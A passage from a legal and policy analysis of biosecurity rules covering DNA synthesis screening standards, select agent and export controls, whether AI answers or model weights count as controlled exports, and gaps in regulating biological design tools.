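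OpenAI endorsed AB 1864 in September. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, described the bill in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* as a "physical safeguard against AI-enabled biological threats". He also called for mandatory national AI safety rules and said the company expected to support federal legislation that raised safety standards, but he did not endorse a particular federal bill on either screening or AI.

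*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) argues that mandatory screening would bring large benefits at modest cost, citing a British estimate of about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. An estimate like this depends heavily on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would prevent, and nobody knows either figure well.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. It would require companies that sell certain synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to check their customers and report suspicious transactions, whether or not public money was involved. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers.

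### Listed sequences or dangerous functions?

A screening law has to define which DNA is dangerous. It can list organisms and toxins and flag any order that resembles them, or it can base the definition on what a sequence does.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that the 2024 framework initially treated a sequence as "of concern" if its best match was to something on the select agent list or, for international orders, the US export control list, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. From 13 October 2026, the framework was to cover any sequence known to contribute to disease or poisoning in humans, whatever organism it came from.

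As in criminal law, lists are easy to apply but can be too short. In a 2023 Federal Register notice, a health department pointed out that genetic material from unlisted organisms may also cause harm in a new setting. Gammack warns that screening based on resemblance to known threats may also become less reliable as AI redesigns sequences.

Defining danger by function reflects the actual risk more closely, but biologists often don't know what a sequence does. *New and Revised Gene Ontology Biological Process Terms Describe Multiorganism Interactions*, a paper on classifying such functions, says that telling harmful ones from harmless ones "is not simple". *The Case for Limiting “Sequences of Concern” to Those with Demonstrated Pathogenic Function* proposes a narrower standard that would spare suppliers many false alarms, partly because screening is costly for them. But a newly designed sequence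 has no demonstrated function until someone makes and tests it, so this standard is weakest for the designs that AI might produce.

Suppliers also need to know how to apply a functional test. Eleven days before the change, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. The functional test needed examples, as does the term "expert-level assistance" in the AI laws.

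The White House replaced the framework about three weeks after the change was due. Under the new policy, NIST will maintain both a list and an algorithm for deciding which sequences are of concern. S. 3741 also combines the two approaches. Commerce would keep a list and could quickly add sequences provisionally, while NIST would study AI models that predict function from sequence. Combining the approaches is probably better than using either alone, because suppliers get a definite list and officials can use function to decide what goes on it.

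California law still contains the old functional test. AB 1864 postpones the test until 13 October 2027, when suppliers will have to apply it even though the federal government has abandoned the framework it came from. Federal officials now have little reason to write the missing guidance, and AB 1864 does not assign a state agency to write it.

### Pathogens and exports

The select agent list also determines who may work with dangerous pathogens in the United States. To keep a listed agent, a laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Agriculture Department. The FBI runs background checks on everyone who will have access, and inspectors visit the site. The laboratory needs approval before it transfers an agent to another registered laboratory, and it must report a theft or loss immediately. The rules also cover some genetic material from listed viruses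 and toxins, so a supplier or customer may need to register before handling certain DNA.

None of this applies to advice. A developer doesn't need to register a model that can explain how to work with a listed agent, because neither the model nor its answers are an agent. But registration makes the advice harder to use, since a novice with even excellent advice still can't legally obtain the agent without approval.

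Many governments coordinate their export controls through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985 and has more than 40 members. Members agree on which pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment should need an export licence, and each then writes the list into its own law. The controls also cover related technology, including know-how.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) is legally binding, unlike the Australia Group's lists. It requires every country to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make or obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw help with those attempts. Countries must also control "related materials", which include technology only if it is covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or appears on a national control list. The resolution therefore probably doesn't require a country to control exports of an AI model that nobody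 has listed.

Under section 744.4 of the US export rules, a company also needs a licence to export any item subject to the rules, even an unlisted one, if it knows that someone will use the item to develop, make or use chemical or biological weapons. Section 744.6 extends this requirement to support that Americans provide, including services, even if they send no controlled item.

"Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness that something is highly probable, which is easier to prove than the purpose required for aiding and abetting. Suppose an American AI company learned that a foreign weapons programme was probably using its chatbot, and left the account open. The company would still be providing a service to the programme's staff, so it could face serious liability under section 744.6 even if it had no wish to help them. Such a case is plausible, since some of the suspicious requests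 that Anthropic has blocked seem to have come from state laboratories.

### Can an answer or a model's weights be a controlled export?

US export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the control list includes technology for producing listed pathogens. So a chatbot's answer to someone abroad could in principle be a controlled export if it contained unpublished information of this kind, even though no person wrote it.

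The main obstacle is that the rules don't cover published information. A court would have to decide whether an AI's answer assembled from published facts still counts as published, and it would face a similar question under the public-information exclusion in the state AI laws.

The outcome could matter a great deal because the government can seek civil penalties for export violations without proving that the company knew about them, so a company could in theory owe a penalty for an answer none of its employees had seen. No court appears to have decided such a case. Licensing suits a deliberate shipment much better than a conversation, because a company can't apply for a licence to export an answer its model hasn't written yet. Controlling which foreign users can reach the model would be more practical.

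A model's weights fit export law better because they are a file that a company chooses to send. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that put some weights on the export control list for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for published weights and for some allied countries.

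On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department's June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on other export powers.

The diffusion rule would have done little about biological weapons. It selected models by computing power, and most specialised biological models were far below its threshold. It also exempted published weights, so a company might have needed a licence to send a powerful model to one foreign laboratory, but not to post the same model online for everyone. The exemption exists because controls on published material raise free-speech problems and would be hard to enforce, but a rule with this exemption makes little sense as a way to keep a dangerous model from attackers.

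### Biological design tools

The AI laws probably don't cover most biological design tools, which aren't as general as the laws require and take far less computing power to train than the laws' threshold. ESM3, a large protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train. That is ten times the lower threshold that President Biden's cancelled order set for biological models, but a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws.

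The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology* describes design tools as a greater risk than language models because they might help create pathogens more dangerous than any in nature. Turning such a design into a weapon would take much more skill, so far fewer people could probably misuse a design tool, though each might do more harm.

Some other rules come close to covering these tools. Since 2021, the US export control list has included software for certain automated DNA synthesizers if it can design and build working genetic elements from digital data. A protein model that isn't tied to such a machine would probably fall outside that entry. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of some laboratory instruments, partly because their data could help train biological design tools.

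A federal policy from July 2026 bans several categories of high-risk life sciences research. According to Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, it applies to computer-based work that results in a dangerous biological agent. Purely computational work is allowed unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as certain foreign institutions. The White House science office will also convene a group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology, which Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) treats as one of the policy's main features. This monitoring places no duty on people who build design tools.

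Legislators could close the gap by restoring a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers would easily understand this rule, but it would also cover many university groups with no compliance staff. Computing power is also a crude measure of danger, because a small model trained on carefully chosen pathogen data might worry a biosecurity expert more than a much larger one trained on plant proteins.

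A law could instead cover any tool that testing shows to have specified dangerous abilities. This would exempt most harmless models, but developers would have to run the test to learn whether the law applied, and officials would have to keep parts of it secret. Public funding for testing would reduce the burden on small laboratories. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to give at least $8 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to develop safety standards for AI in biology with outside experts.

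Another proposal is to restrict the most sensitive training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from a wide range of organisms, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. If a law required all developers to do this, models would probably be less useful for developing vaccines and treatments for those viruses. Legislators could let approved researchers use the data, or let only vetted users run the finished tools, but scientists without the right connections might wait months for permission, and outsiders would find it harder to check published results.

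Mandatory synthesis screening would barely affect computational research, because it applies only when someone tries to turn a design into DNA. The burden would fall mainly on suppliers and, as Esvelt points out, on biosafety officers at research institutions. That makes it the most attractive of these options for now. But screening has to detect new designs, so the functional test matters a great deal, and it works only where suppliers are required to screen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the new federal policy applies only in the United States and that scientists can alter existing DNA instead of ordering it made from scratch. She calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural epidemic.
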